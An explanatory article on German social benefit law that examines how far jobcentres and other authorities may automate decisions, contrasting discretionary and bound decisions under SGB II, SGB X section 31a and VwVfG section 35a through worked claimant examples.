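# Human discretion in AI-assisted social benefit decisions: the legal limits on automation in Germany and comparable countries

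## How a benefit decision is made and where software enters

A social benefit decision is a public authority's ruling on whether a person receives a payment or service from the welfare state, how much, and on what terms. German statutes fix the outcome of some decisions and leave the authority a choice, called discretion, in others. An authority may issue certain decisions with no official involved, but under German law a person should generally make those that involve discretion. In AI-assisted decisions, software prepares, recommends or drafts, and an official formally decides.

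Suppose a woman on basic income support wants to open a bicycle repair shop and asks her jobcentre for a discretionary start-up allowance. A program evaluates her file, recommends refusal and drafts the letter. The official in charge opens the case and clicks "approve" eight seconds later. Legally, he has made the decision, but it is hard to say what he did beyond letting the recommendation pass. No German statute specifies how long he must spend reviewing the case or what he must examine.

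Software is more likely to advise the official who decides a claim than to refuse the claim without any official involved. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) report in *Germany* that authorities have barely used fully automated systems so far, while decision support has spread to many fields and faces no strong legal barriers. They warn that officials may accept the software's recommendation uncritically instead of exercising the discretion that the statute gives them.

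### The codes

Three of the numbered books of the Social Code (Sozialgesetzbuch, SGB) matter most to people without work or income. SGB II covers people who can work but cannot live on what they have, together with their households. Since 1 July 2026, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Sozialgesetzbuch (SGB) Zweites Buch (II)* (2003) has used the name Grundsicherungsgeld for the monthly payment, which was previously called Bürgergeld. Jobcentres administer it, and most of them are joint bodies of the Federal Employment Agency and the local authority. SGB III covers unemployment insurance and the promotion of employment, which the Agency runs. SGB XII provides social assistance for people in need whom SGB II does not cover, chiefly those past retirement age or permanently unable to work.

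These books determine what a person can get. The authority reaches its decision mainly under SGB X, the book on social administrative procedure (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, *Zehntes Buch Sozialgesetzbuch*, consolidated edition, 2001). Outside social and tax law, the Administrative Procedure Act (Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, VwVfG) of 1976 governs administrative procedure. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer recount that the ministries of finance and social affairs insisted on keeping their own codes when the VwVfG was being drafted, and that German law has since had a "three column system" consisting of the VwVfG, SGB X and the Fiscal Code.

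The legislature tries to keep the administrative procedure laws parallel. Sections 35 and 35a VwVfG (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1976) have the same headings as sections 31 and 31a SGB X, on the concept of the administrative act and on its fully automated issue. But the rules sometimes differ. The VwVfG allows an authority to skip the hearing of the person affected when it issues decisions with the help of automatic devices, while section 24 SGB X does not list this exception. Anyone applying an argument about the VwVfG to a jobcentre therefore has to compare the wording of the two laws first.

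Two EU regulations apply in addition to the German codes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The AI Act imposes duties that depend on an AI system's risk, and it requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include systems that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public benefits.

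### Three kinds of software

Tax and social administration began using computers for routine mass procedures in the 1960s, and the VwVfG had rules on decisions made "with the help of automatic devices" from the start. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, gives the traffic light as an everyday example of an algorithmic decision. Stampfl (2024), in *Wie verändert KI die Sozialversicherung?*, draws on historical work about pension insurance to argue that computing and social law drove each other's development, because more differentiated rules needed more data processing, which in turn made even more differentiated rules workable.

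The oldest kind of software is the fixed-rule program. Programmers translate the statute into instructions, such as the amount to add for a child of eight or the part of a wage to disregard, and the same inputs always give the same result. Anyone with access to the rules can retrace the calculation. Mistakes come from translating the statute incorrectly or from the input, because the calculation leaves out any fact for which the form has no field.

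A statistical model, by contrast, is built from past data. Developers run a learning procedure on thousands of earlier cases with known results to obtain a formula that assigns each new case a score or category. Since 2023, the construction industry's accident insurer has used a system to identify firms with a raised risk of accidents so that inspectors can visit them first. Haufe's *Netzwerk KI* lists it among the flagship projects of the German labour and social administration. Such a score reflects how cases with similar recorded features turned out, not what anyone is entitled to.

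Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, generate text from patterns in very large collections of text. They can summarise a file, sort incoming letters or draft a refusal with reasons, but they can also write fluently about a document that is not in the file. An official may see the output of all these programs side by side on his screen, and how well he can check it depends on which program produced it. He can recalculate a sum but not a score, and to check a summary he has to read the file, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

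### From application to social court

Under Section 8 SGB X, the administrative procedure includes examining the conditions, preparing the decision and issuing it. Software that only prepares a decision is therefore used within the procedure, and the authority's procedural duties apply to that preparation too.

Most benefit procedures begin with an application. Authorities must open a procedure where the law obliges them to act on an application, but are otherwise largely free to decide whether and when to open one. Any kind of software can help at this stage by checking forms for gaps or sorting attachments. However, authorities may not refuse an application because they think it hopeless, so an online form that stopped a claimant from submitting because a built-in calculator showed no entitlement would conflict with section 20. The federal government wants digital applications to become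 the norm under SGB III, and its draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung und Digitalisierung der Arbeitsförderung* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would also make automating the Agency's procedures a statutory aim.

The authority then investigates the facts on its own initiative. It decides how far to investigate, but must consider everything relevant to the individual case, including facts that favour the claimant. It can obtain records and hear witnesses, and tax offices must disclose what they know about the claimant's income and assets. Much of this is data exchange, which software does well. Jobcentres already match their records automatically against employment data every quarter, and under a government action plan, AI systems would search wider sets of data for signs of abuse. *Jobcenter sollen jetzt KI einsetzen um Bürgergeld-Überzahlungen und Betrug aufzuspüren*, an article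 on a claimants' news site, points out that the plan specifies neither a product nor error rates, and that a match proves little by itself. The job may already be included in the benefit calculation, or the claimant may have received the wages in a different month.

Another article from the same site, *Grundsicherung wird automatisiert*, gives an example of what a program can miss. A 58-year-old woman with a part-time job renews her claim online. Her wages and rent are in the system, but her bank account also shows a transfer of 600 euros. She explains that an acquaintance has repaid a private loan, and attaches proof. A program that registers only the incoming money cannot distinguish the repayment from income. Section 31a SGB X permits fully automated decisions where there is no reason for an official to handle the case, but it obliges the authority to take account of statements like hers.

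Before an authority interferes with a right that someone already has, for instance by cutting a current benefit, it must normally let that person comment on the decisive facts. A program can easily send the invitation to comment, but if the person replies in ordinary sentences, a fixed-rule program cannot use the reply until someone converts it into data entries. The person may also inspect the file, but while the procedure is still running, section 25 SGB X excludes drafts and work that directly prepares the decision. A program's recommendation could well count as such work.

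Once the authority has the facts, it applies the statute. Much of the work for the monthly payment is arithmetic, which fixed-rule programs handle well. The authority adds the amounts for each household member to rent and heating, then subtracts countable income. The start-up allowance for the woman's repair shop requires more judgement. Under section 3 SGB II, the jobcentre can grant such help so far as it is necessary for integration into work, and has to consider her suitability, her personal and family situation, how long she is likely to need help and how lasting the integration would be. The last two are forecasts, and a statistical model can estimate how long people with similar records stayed on benefits. The jobcentre must still make a legal judgement, which past data cannot supply, about whether the allowance is necessary in her case.

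The last step is choosing the outcome. The monthly payment leaves no choice, because the amount follows once the conditions are met, so a program that has calculated it correctly has in substance produced the decision. For the allowance, the word "can" in the statute lets the jobcentre choose between granting and refusing. Software can technically take this step too. A fixed rule can refuse everyone below some threshold, a statistical model can rank the applicants, and a language model can write a paragraph that reads like a careful weighing of the woman's circumstances. The last of these is perhaps the most troublesome, because the paragraph looks the same whether or not anybody has weighed her circumstances.

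The result becomes binding as an administrative act (Verwaltungsakt). Section 31 SGB X defines this as a measure by which an authority regulates an individual case under public law, with direct legal effect outside the authority. An internal recommendation binds nobody outside the authority, and the claimant cannot challenge it separately. German procedural law therefore focuses on the official's click and treats everything before it as preparation.

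A written administrative act is void if it does not show which authority issued it. It normally also carries the signature or name of a responsible person, but both may be omitted if the authority issues it with the help of automatic devices. An unsigned letter from a jobcentre can therefore be valid, and its recipient cannot tell from the signature line whether an official studied her case, approved the decision without studying it, or never saw it. She should be able to learn more from the reasons in the letter, which for a discretionary decision must show the authority's considerations. The letter must also state how, where and by when she can contest the decision.

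In October 2025 the VBG, another statutory accident insurer, introduced a program that uses a language model to turn the officialese in such letters into plain German. Staff mark a passage, receive a suggestion, and decide whether to use or alter it. According to Haufe, the program helps with about 4.2 million letters a year. Most simplifications are probably harmless, but one that drops a condition from the operative part changes the decision itself, because under section 39 SGB X an administrative act takes effect with the content that the authority communicates.

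A claimant who disagrees files an objection (Widerspruch), and the authority has to review its own decision. Jobcentres received 501,667 objections in 2025, according to *KI-Überlastung in Jobcentern* (2026). They decided 476,728 and changed the original decision in 147,213 of those, a little under a third. This share is not the error rate for benefit decisions in general, because people mostly contest decisions they believe are wrong. The Agency attributed 42,303 of the changes to a wrong application of the law. In nearly half of the changed cases, the jobcentre could only decide afresh after the claimant had supplied missing documents or otherwise cooperated. Software that applied the law better would not fix many of these cases, because the amount would still be calculated from incomplete information.

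Claimants also use software. Andrea Nahles, who heads the Federal Employment Agency, said in a radio interview that objections that might once have taken half a page now run to ten pages, and that some contain invented content. Her staff first thought of having AI respond to AI, but Presse Augsburg's *Arbeitsagentur erfasst mehr Widersprüche wegen KI* reports that she did not think this could be the long-term solution. Nobody has counted how many objections chatbots write.

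If the objection fails, the claimant can go to the social court. She does not have to argue like a lawyer. Her claim has to identify the parties and what she wants, and the court investigates the facts itself (*Sozialgerichte warnen vor KI-Klagen*, 2026). According to figures from two claimants' organisations and a lawyers' association, cited in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026), about one in three court actions against jobcentres that ended in 2025 led to at least a partial correction. From January to July 2026, new actions rose by about 19 per cent on the year before, and applications for urgent court orders rose by 125 per cent. The Bundesregierung's SGB III bill reports that the Federal Employment Agency expects to lose a considerable part of its staff to retirement and turnover by 2032, and presents digitalisation as a way to make up for the loss.

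## Discretion, margins of assessment and bound decisions

How much of a retiring official's work a program could take over depends partly on how much choice the law gave the official. Most benefit provisions consist of conditions and an outcome. In a bound decision (gebundene Entscheidung), the law fixes the outcome, and the authority must order it once a person meets the conditions. The *Dreizehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Zweiten Buches Sozialgesetzbuch und anderer Gesetze* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), the reform of SGB II that took effect in July 2026, contains several bound decisions. For example, a jobseeker who cannot prove that he made the job applications the jobcentre required loses 30 per cent of the standard allowance, normally for three months, unless he had an important reason or the cut would cause exceptional hardship. The jobcentre cannot impose a 10 per cent cut or issue a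 warning instead.

Discretion (Ermessen) is a choice of outcome that arises only after a person has met a provision's conditions. Von Blumröder and Breiter write in *Die Nutzung maschineller Lernsysteme für den Erlass verwaltungsrechtlicher Ermessensentscheidungen* (2020) that an official has discretion when the law allows more than one course of action, including doing nothing. They add that the choice is never free, because it must be lawful and serve the provision's purpose.

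A bound decision can still be difficult. Finding out whether the jobseeker had an important reason may take an hour of conversation, and people can disagree about the answer. "Important reason" is an indeterminate legal term, meaning an open statutory term whose interpretation and application the courts normally review in full. If the jobcentre thinks a sick child was not an important reason and the judge disagrees, the judge's view prevails. Where the jobcentre has discretion, however, the judge must accept its choice unless the jobcentre made a legal error, even if the judge would have chosen differently.

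Occasionally, courts also leave an authority some freedom in judging whether a condition is met, known as a margin of assessment (Beurteilungsspielraum). The standard cases are oral examinations and superiors' appraisals of civil servants, because a judge cannot recreate the examination or the years of working together. The court then checks whether the authority had the facts right, followed the procedure, applied generally accepted standards and excluded irrelevant considerations. Such margins are rare because the German constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees everyone access to the courts against public authorities. That guarantee would offer little protection if authorities could make the final decision on every vaguely worded condition.

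### "May", "should" and "must"

The verb in the provision usually shows whether the authority has discretion. "Must", or a plain statement that the authority grants something, indicates a bound decision. "May" or "can" (kann) normally gives discretion. "Should" (soll) lies in between. According to betanet, an online guide to social law for claimants, the authority must as a rule grant a "should" benefit when the conditions are met, and has discretion only in an atypical case. The official must therefore first decide whether the case is atypical, which the Federal Social Court (Bundessozialgericht), the highest court for benefit disputes, treats as a question of law that courts review in full.

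The 2026 reform uses all three verbs in its rules on cooperation. If a jobseeker misses an invitation to an interview without an important reason, the jobcentre may order them in writing to apply for jobs or join a course. If the jobseeker does not take the steps in their cooperation plan, the jobcentre must issue an order. Before it cuts the benefit of someone it knows has a mental illness, the jobcentre should hear that person face to face.

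Sometimes the verb is ambiguous. Under the new section 3a SGB II, placing people in work or training takes priority over other help with integration into work, but an exception "can exist" where such help offers better prospects of lasting work. This could mean that the jobcentre may choose whether to make an exception. It could also mean that the exception applies whenever the other help offers better prospects, in which case the jobcentre must forecast those prospects but has no discretion over whether to make the exception.

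Discretion can concern whether to act (Entschließungsermessen), which measure to take (Auswahlermessen), or both. An authority that must help but can choose the form of help has only Auswahlermessen.

Courts have also developed the concept of intended discretion (intendiertes Ermessen). It applies where a provision uses "may" but its purpose implies one normal outcome, so the authority has to weigh the matter only in unusual cases. The Federal Administrative Court took this approach in a judgment of 16 June 1997 on the revocation of subsidies. It held that authorities should normally revoke a subsidy if the recipient has not fulfilled the subsidy's purpose, because they must manage public money economically. One objection is that this turns "may" into "should", although the legislature could have written "should" itself.

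Section 3 SGB II requires economy and thrift, but it also provides that people should receive integration benefits without delay once they have applied for support, according to the consolidated text of the Bundesministerium der Justiz. Thrift is therefore one consideration among several, and a weak basis for applying the same reasoning to integration benefits and treating refusal as the normal result. It is probably a better argument for choosing the cheaper of two suitable measures than for refusing both.

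In some cases the facts leave only one lawful choice. German lawyers call this a reduction of discretion to zero (Ermessensreduzierung auf Null). In betanet's example, an authority can in principle choose between several benefits, but only one of them would meet the person's need. The authority then has to grant that benefit, and the person can enforce it like any other legal claim.

### The right to a proper decision

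Section 38 SGB I, as reproduced in Lexmea's *SGB I*, gives people a claim to social benefits unless the law authorises the authority to decide at its discretion. Under section 39, the authority must use its discretion in line with the purpose of the authorisation and within the legal limits, and the claimant has a right to this proper exercise of discretion. The woman who wants to open a bicycle repair shop is therefore entitled to a proper decision on the start-up allowance, though not to the allowance itself, and she can go to court if the jobcentre does not decide properly.

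General administrative law has almost the same rule in section 40 VwVfG. A teaching sheet from Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin quotes the rule and explains that, because of the separation of powers, the court reviews whether the authority's choice was lawful but not whether it was expedient, and does not substitute its own choice.

Where the law does not specify the content of a right in detail, the general part of the Social Code (SGB I, Bundesagentur für Arbeit edition) requires the authority to consider the person's circumstances, needs and means, as well as local conditions. The authority should also follow the person's wishes so far as they are reasonable. Under Section 2, authorities exercising discretion must bear in mind the social rights listed in SGB I and make sure that people can realise those rights as fully as possible.

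The purpose of a benefit can also count against a claimant. In *Ermessensausübung bei nachgeholter Mitwirkung in der Grundsicherung im Alter und bei Erwerbsunfähigkeit* (2024), the Munich Social Court (SG München) dealt with an authority's refusal of social assistance to an applicant who had not cooperated. If an applicant cooperates later, the authority has discretion over paying for the months in between. The court held that the authority must take into account that social assistance exists to relieve present hardship, not to compensate people afterwards for unmet needs. This is a first-instance judgment, and an applicant who borrowed money for food in those months could argue that the hardship continues as debt.

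### A driving licence from the placement budget

A 34-year-old man in a rural district receives basic income support. A logistics firm 28 kilometres away has made him a written offer of a permanent job, provided he has a car licence by the start of December. The early shift begins at 5:30, but the first bus leaves at 6:40. A driving school estimates that the licence will cost 3,200 euros, and he asks the jobcentre to pay.

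Section 16 SGB II requires the jobcentre to provide placement services and allows it to grant further benefits from SGB III. These further benefits include support from the placement budget (Vermittlungsbudget), which covers costs of finding and starting work. Under section 44 SGB III, unemployed people may receive this support if it is necessary for their integration into work. It covers appropriate costs that the employer is not expected to bear, and the authority decides its extent. The 2026 reform, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, changes only a cross-reference and the name of the monthly payment in section 16, and leaves section 44 unchanged.

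The jobcentre first has to find out whether the offer is genuine and whether the job is subject to social insurance, as section 44 requires. It also needs to know whether there is a works bus or a colleague who could give him a lift, whether the firm would contribute to the cost, and whether anything, such as poor eyesight or an earlier driving ban, could prevent him from getting a licence. The jobcentre can get any of these facts wrong, and if the case goes to court, the judge can investigate them again.

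The jobcentre must next decide whether the licence is necessary. "Necessary" is an indeterminate legal term, so the jobcentre first has to settle what it means. It might be enough that the licence clearly improves the man's chances, or he might have to show that he could not get this job without it, or even that he could not get any suitable job. A court would decide the meaning for itself. The jobcentre then has to apply the term to his case, which involves forecasting whether the firm would take him without a licence after all, whether he can pass both tests by December and whether he will keep the job. Lawyers disagree about how far a court should accept these forecasts, and so about whether the jobcentre has a margin of assessment in making them. Even those who favour one would not extend it to the meaning of "necessary" or to facts such as the bus timetable.

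The jobcentre also considers the new priority for placement at this stage. Here, the priority is compatible with paying for driving lessons, because they make the placement possible. The comparison would be harder if a warehouse within walking distance offered him a three-month contract starting on Monday. The labour ministry, BMAS (2026), has explained that lasting integration remains an aim despite the priority and that the system should still avoid revolving-door effects, in which people soon return to benefits. The jobcentre would have to consider whether the permanent job was worth the wait and the cost of the licence.

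If the licence is not necessary, for instance because the works bus stops near his home, the jobcentre has to refuse. It has no discretion at that point, although the provision contains the word "may".

If the licence is necessary, the jobcentre can choose whether to pay and how much. It can pay the whole 3,200 euros, or pay for the theory course first and the driving lessons once he has passed the theory test. It can also contribute a fixed sum, or look for a cheaper way to get him to work, such as a moped, if the firm would accept that. In choosing, it may consider the state of the budget, how long the job is likely to last and the fact that he has two children to support. But it may cover only "appropriate" costs, so the outcome side of the provision also contains an open term.

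A statistical model could give limited help with the forecast. Von Blumröder and Breiter examined whether section 16 was suitable for machine learning and doubted that it was. Motivation and health strongly influence whether someone settles into work, but developers can hardly turn them into reliable data. Two people with identical entries in the data set may therefore fare differently. Von Blumröder and Breiter also questioned whether the constitutional guarantee of equality would allow a model to use characteristics such as age when their link with success is uncertain. Even with a perfect forecast, the jobcentre would still have to decide whether to spend 3,200 euros on this man's chance of a job.

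The same case illustrates the recognised errors of discretion. Suppose the refusal letter reads, "The jobcentre does not pay for driving licences." The official has decided as if there were no choice to make, which is a failure to exercise discretion (Ermessensausfall). An official who believes he must follow a program's recommendation makes the same error, even if the recommendation is sensible.

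Caritas, a Catholic welfare organisation, distinguishes a milder form in its glossary, in which the authority wrongly believes that one particular outcome is unavailable. For example, an official might know that he can pay the full cost or nothing, but think that the law rules out paying half. The teaching sheet from Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin groups both forms together. The difference hardly matters to the claimant, since in neither case has the official considered all the options.

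An authority exceeds its discretion (Ermessensüberschreitung) when it orders something that the provision does not allow. The jobcentre would do so if it also paid the man a living allowance from the placement budget during his lessons, because section 44 excludes living costs. The claimant is unlikely to complain about this error because it is in his favour.

The jobcentre misuses its discretion (Ermessensfehlgebrauch) if it lets irrelevant considerations influence its choice or ignores relevant ones. It might refuse because the man filed four objections last year, or discuss the budget at length without mentioning the job offer. This error is harder to detect than a refusal to consider the case, and claimants often depend on the reasons in the letter to find it. A fixed ceiling in the jobcentre's internal guidelines is not in itself misuse, provided the official can depart from it.

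The jobcentre's discretion might also shrink to a single lawful outcome. If this is the only job within the man's reach, he has no other way of getting there, and the jobcentre has money left in its budget, a refusal would be hard to defend. The jobcentre could usually still choose between paying everything at once and paying in stages. He would have an enforceable claim to the full 3,200 euros only if the facts also ruled out every other lawful way of helping him.

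### "Appropriate" housing costs

Under section 22 SGB II, the jobcentre recognises the cost of a home so far as it is appropriate. "Appropriate" is an indeterminate legal term, and the provision contains no "may" at this point. The test is therefore not discretionary, even though the local authority sets the limits and they differ from one district to the next. In its judgment B 7b AS 18/06 R of 7 November 2006, the Federal Social Court began to work out how authorities should apply the term. They multiply a suitable floor area by a price per square metre for modest homes in the area, which they must obtain from local rent data with a coherent method.

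Courts review the result fully, but in practice they can do only so much to correct a wrong one. On 30 January 2019, in case B 14 AS 24/18 R, the Federal Social Court held that judges may not construct their own rent limit when the authority's method fails. They must give the authority a chance to repair it and, if it cannot, fall back on the rent ceilings for housing benefit plus 10 per cent. A program might well calculate local rent limits better than a clerk with a spreadsheet, and this would not remove any discretion. But the rent data cannot fully show whether a particular tenant could actually find a flat at that price.

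The 2026 reform made the rules on housing costs more complicated. During a tenant's first year on the benefit, a grace period, the jobcentre generally recognises the actual rent, but now only up to one and a half times the amount considered appropriate. It may recognise more in an individual case if the costs are unavoidable or the household includes children.

For example, a mother and her son might pay 1,000 euros in rent in an area where 600 euros count as appropriate for two people. If no other limit applies, the jobcentre has to recognise 900 euros, which any program can work out. It has discretion over the remaining 100 euros because the household includes a child. A couple without children in the same flat would first have to show that the extra cost was "unavoidable", another indeterminate legal term. If the local authority has also set a maximum price per square metre, rent above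 it counts as inappropriate from the start, even in the grace period.

### Overpayments

Withdrawing a benefit is harder than refusing it, because the person may have relied on the decision. Section 45 SGB X governs the withdrawal of favourable decisions that were unlawful from the start. Suppose a jobcentre has granted a woman 250 euros a month too much for eight months because it recorded her wages incorrectly. Before withdrawing the decision, it has to establish that the decision was unlawful and then ask whether she relied on it and whether her reliance deserves protection when weighed against the public interest.

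As von Blumröder and Breiter point out, this weighing of interests is one of the conditions for withdrawal, and a court reviews it in full. It resembles an exercise of discretion, and some of the considerations are the same, including the amount of the loss, how long the decision stood, who was to blame and whether the recipient has spent the money. The authority can choose whether to withdraw the decision only if the recipient's reliance does not deserve protection.

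Whether the authority can also withdraw the decision for the past depends mainly on her conduct. It can do so if she deceived the authority, gave false or incomplete information intentionally or through gross negligence, or knew that the decision was wrong or failed to see this through gross negligence. For social assistance under SGB XII, the authority still has discretion in these cases and might, for example, waive part of the sum for a sick pensioner who was careless but not dishonest. Under SGB II it has no such discretion, because section 40 SGB II refers to section 330 SGB III, which requires the authority to withdraw the decision for the past as well when one of these grounds applies. The 2026 reform did not change this.

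For the woman on basic income support, the outcome now depends almost entirely on whether she was grossly negligent. If she reported her wages correctly and could not be expected to notice the mistake, she keeps the 2,000 euros. If the mistake should have been obvious to her, the jobcentre must demand the money back, even if the official sympathises with her. The Federal Social Court judges gross negligence by the person's own capacity to understand, so an accountant may be at fault for missing a mistake in a confusing letter when someone who reads German poorly would not be. The official therefore needs to know quite a lot about her, even though the decision is bound.

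von Blumröder and Breiter consider section 45 a better candidate for machine learning than section 16. Developers could enter the amount and the duration as numbers and blame as a yes or no, and a trained model would then state whether a withdrawal was lawful and expedient. They concede that blame often involves grey areas. They also warn against using past decisions merely because they have become final, since many unlawful ones are final only because nobody contested them. For their model, however, they deliberately treat the weighing of interests and the discretion as one, because the considerations overlap. An official who reads "lawful and expedient" on his screen cannot tell whether the model is predicting what a court would hold or recommending a choice that the law leaves to him. For money already paid out under SGB II, he has no such choice, and expediency should not come into it.

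They also gave fictional cases to ten employees of a social welfare office, half of whom saw simulated output from such a model. The employees favoured withdrawal for the future in 47 of 50 answers, but for the past in only 21 of 50. The sample is very small, but the difference is plausible because recipients have not yet spent future payments.

Once the jobcentre has withdrawn the decision for the past, the woman has to repay the 2,000 euros. Under the 2026 reform, the jobcentre may generally deduct such debts from current benefits, but it must do so where section 24 SGB X allows it to skip the hearing because the claim is below 70 euros. A program could make these small deductions because they require no discretion, but the jobcentre has to decide whether to deduct the woman's 2,000 euros.

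## When German law allows a decision with no official involved

A program that correctly calculates a 60-euro deduction still needs legal permission to order it without an official. German procedural law had no provision for this until 2017. The VwVfG of 1976 mentioned only administrative acts issued "with the help of automatic devices", and lawyers disagreed about whether a machine could issue one alone. Critics argued from 1959 that an official measure requires an act of human will. Ludwigs and Velling (2023), in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, side with a reply dating from 1964. On this view, officials supply the human will when they decide to hand a procedure over to a program, so each result counts as the authority's own.

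The legislature settled the argument in 2016 with an act to modernise tax procedure. The government's December 2015 draft contained a provision on fully automated tax decisions. In May 2016 the finance committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, recommended adding one provision to the VwVfG and another to SGB X. All three provisions took effect on 1 January 2017 and were meant to save time and money. Guckelberger calls this recognition of the fully automated administrative act a turning point.

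### The three provisions compared

Section 35a VwVfG, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic devices if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Section 31a SGB X allows a fully automated act if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, quoted in Haufe's *Abgabenordnung § 155 Steuerfestsetzung*, sets nearly the same condition for tax offices, which may rely on the information they hold and the taxpayer's declarations.

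| | Section 35a VwVfG | Section 31a SGB X | Section 155(4) Fiscal Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Administrative acts under the VwVfG | Administrative acts under the Social Code | Tax assessments and the crediting of tax already paid |
| Permission in a separate provision | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Discretion or margin of assessment | Expressly excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
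| Reason for an official to handle the case | Not a condition | Rules out full automation | Rules out full automation |
| Facts the program would miss | Duty to consider them, in section 24 VwVfG | Duty to consider them, in the second sentence | Field in the tax return for facts that call for an official |

Section 35a does not apply to social benefits, because section 2 VwVfG excludes procedures under the Social Code. A claimant therefore cannot rely on section 35a directly.

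Because full automation requires separate permission, an authority cannot choose for itself which procedures to fully automate. According to Ludwigs and Velling, a statute, a regulation or a by-law can grant the permission, but the authority's internal guidelines cannot. The more the decisions affect fundamental rights, the more likely parliament itself has to act. Lawmakers should also make the choice because automation can delay the changes they make to the law. Whenever they amend a law that a program applies, someone has to rewrite the program, which can take a long time, and lawmakers should decide where to accept that delay.

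For social benefits, the legislature authorised fully automated decisions in a single provision covering the entire Social Code. Section 31a does not list suitable benefits, so the administration largely decides which ones qualify. This authorisation is rather generous, given that the monthly payment secures people's subsistence. It must also satisfy Article 22 GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

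In another respect, section 31a is stricter than section 35a. Section 35a's exclusion of discretion would not prevent a program from ordering the 30 per cent cut for unproven job applications, because that decision involves no discretion. But somebody has to judge whether the jobseeker had an important reason. According to the finance committee's report, which Ludwigs and Velling quote, section 31a requires an official where there is discretion or a margin of assessment, and also where automatic devices cannot apply a statutory condition to the facts. The cut itself rests on a different section 31a, in SGB II, which deals with benefit reductions.

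Some commentators want to read a similar limit into section 35a. They argue that the legislature excluded margins of assessment because open statutory terms are complex, and that many terms that courts review in full are just as complex. Ludwigs and Velling reject this because neither the wording nor the drafting history supports it. They see no such obstacle to the limit under section 31a, where a term that is hard to interpret and apply is a reason to involve an official.

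### Does section 31a allow automated discretion?

Suppose a jobcentre let a program refuse the start-up allowance for the bicycle repair shop without any official seeing the file. Section 31a does not mention discretion, so the jobcentre would breach it only if discretion is itself a reason for an official to handle the case.

The wording gives the jobcentre a respectable argument. The legislature expressly excluded discretion in section 35a but not in section 31a, although it passed both in the same act. Section 31a also refers to the individual case, which could mean that the reason for involving an official must be something unusual about the woman's file, whereas the jobcentre has discretion over every application for the allowance. Section 9 of SGB X, in the edition published by the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, also contains a general instruction to conduct procedures simply, expediently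 and quickly.

The tax provision offers some further support. It allows tax offices to issue, correct, withdraw, revoke, set aside or amend decisions automatically, and in German procedural law, withdrawing or revoking a decision often involves discretion. However, much of tax assessment involves no discretion, so the list may simply cover everything that can happen to an assessment after the office issues it.

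The legislative materials support the opposite reading. The finance committee considered an official mandatory under section 31a where the authority has discretion. In explaining section 35a, it reasoned that exercising discretion and assessing the facts of an individual case both presuppose an act of human will. Courts may use such explanations to interpret a statute but are not bound by them. The committee's explanation deserves more weight than usual because the committee proposed the provision. But it also proposed section 35a, which expressly excludes discretionary decisions, so it could have written the same exclusion into section 31a.

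The drafting history probably explains the difference. The committee wanted the VwVfG and SGB X to keep pace with the Fiscal Code, and for social benefits it adopted the wording that the government had already drafted for tax. If so, the social benefits rule omits discretion because the tax wording did, and the omission does not show that the committee meant to give jobcentres more freedom than other authorities.

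Comparing the two codes also supports this reading. If section 31a allowed automated discretion, a program could refuse the woman's start-up allowance, while an authority acting under the VwVfG would need an official to refuse an established company a discretionary subsidy. The person with less money would then have the weaker protection, which is hard to justify.

The exclusion in section 35a does not bind later legislatures, which limits this argument. Ludwigs and Velling describe it as a warning that lawmakers can disregard, within constitutional limits, when they legislate for a particular field. They also point out that Bavaria's 2022 digital law does not expressly exclude discretion from full automation. A supporter of automated discretion could therefore argue that section 31a is a deliberate exception for social benefits, but would have to explain why the committee described it differently.

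In *Verwaltungsautomatisierung nach dem Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens*, Birner (2023) concludes that full automation and discretion are incompatible under the model behind all three provisions. He finds traces of automated discretion in tax procedure but considers them isolated exceptions that do not fit the system. In *Verwaltungsautomation 2.0*, Busche (2023) also discusses discretion as a possible reason to handle a case individually under section 31a.

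Busche and Birner are both more open to automation when they discuss what the law should be rather than what it is. Busche considers discretion an unsuitable criterion and would instead examine how complex the particular procedure is. He objects that the present approach would impose a blanket ban on automation in large parts of public administration. Birner also treats complexity as the decisive factor. Their criticism is plausible, since a discretionary decision about a small standard payment may be easier than a bound decision about gross negligence, but it is mainly an argument for changing the statute.

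On balance, the committee's reading is more convincing, and the jobcentre should not have let the program refuse the allowance. But the law's text does not address the question, so an authority could still argue the opposite in court.

Commentators also disagree about whether section 35a excludes full automation when discretion has shrunk to a single lawful outcome. Some say it does, because the provision being applied still gives the authority discretion in principle. Ludwigs and Velling, who count Guckelberger among those who share their view, argue that an authority with only one lawful option is in substance making a bound decision. But they accept full automation only where general reasons, such as administrative guidelines, have removed the choice.

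This restriction matters for the man who needs a driving licence because any reasons that would oblige the jobcentre to pay come from his particular situation. A program would first have to assess that situation correctly to establish that no official needed to do so.

The exclusion also covers intended discretion, because the authority must still check whether each case is unusual. Ludwigs and Velling agree with Martini and Nink that this check is an obstacle to full automation.

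### Who notices that a case is unusual

Section 31a is hard to apply in practice, even to a bound decision. It requires that there be no reason for an official to handle the case, but if no official sees the case, the program has to detect any such reason.

Programs deal with this by diverting cases to officials, which German lawyers call Aussteuerung. A fixed rule might divert every file with a bank deposit that matches neither wages nor benefits. Authorities can also divert whole groups of cases, and Ludwigs and Velling mention refusals of favourable decisions as an example from practice. An official then sees each refusal before it is issued. But a program that diverts only refusals would still issue an award that is 80 euros a month too low without an official seeing it.

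Under the second sentence of section 31a, an authority that uses automatic devices to issue administrative acts must also consider a claimant's factual statements if they matter to the individual case and the automatic process would not have established them. The VwVfG contains the same duty, and a bill in the state parliament of Baden-Württemberg copied it into state law together with section 35a.

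The 58-year-old woman's explanation that the 600 euros were a repaid loan meets both conditions, because it affects her countable income and the program had data only on the deposit. If she had repeated the rent already stored in the system, the duty would not apply, so not every comment requires an official to examine the whole application.

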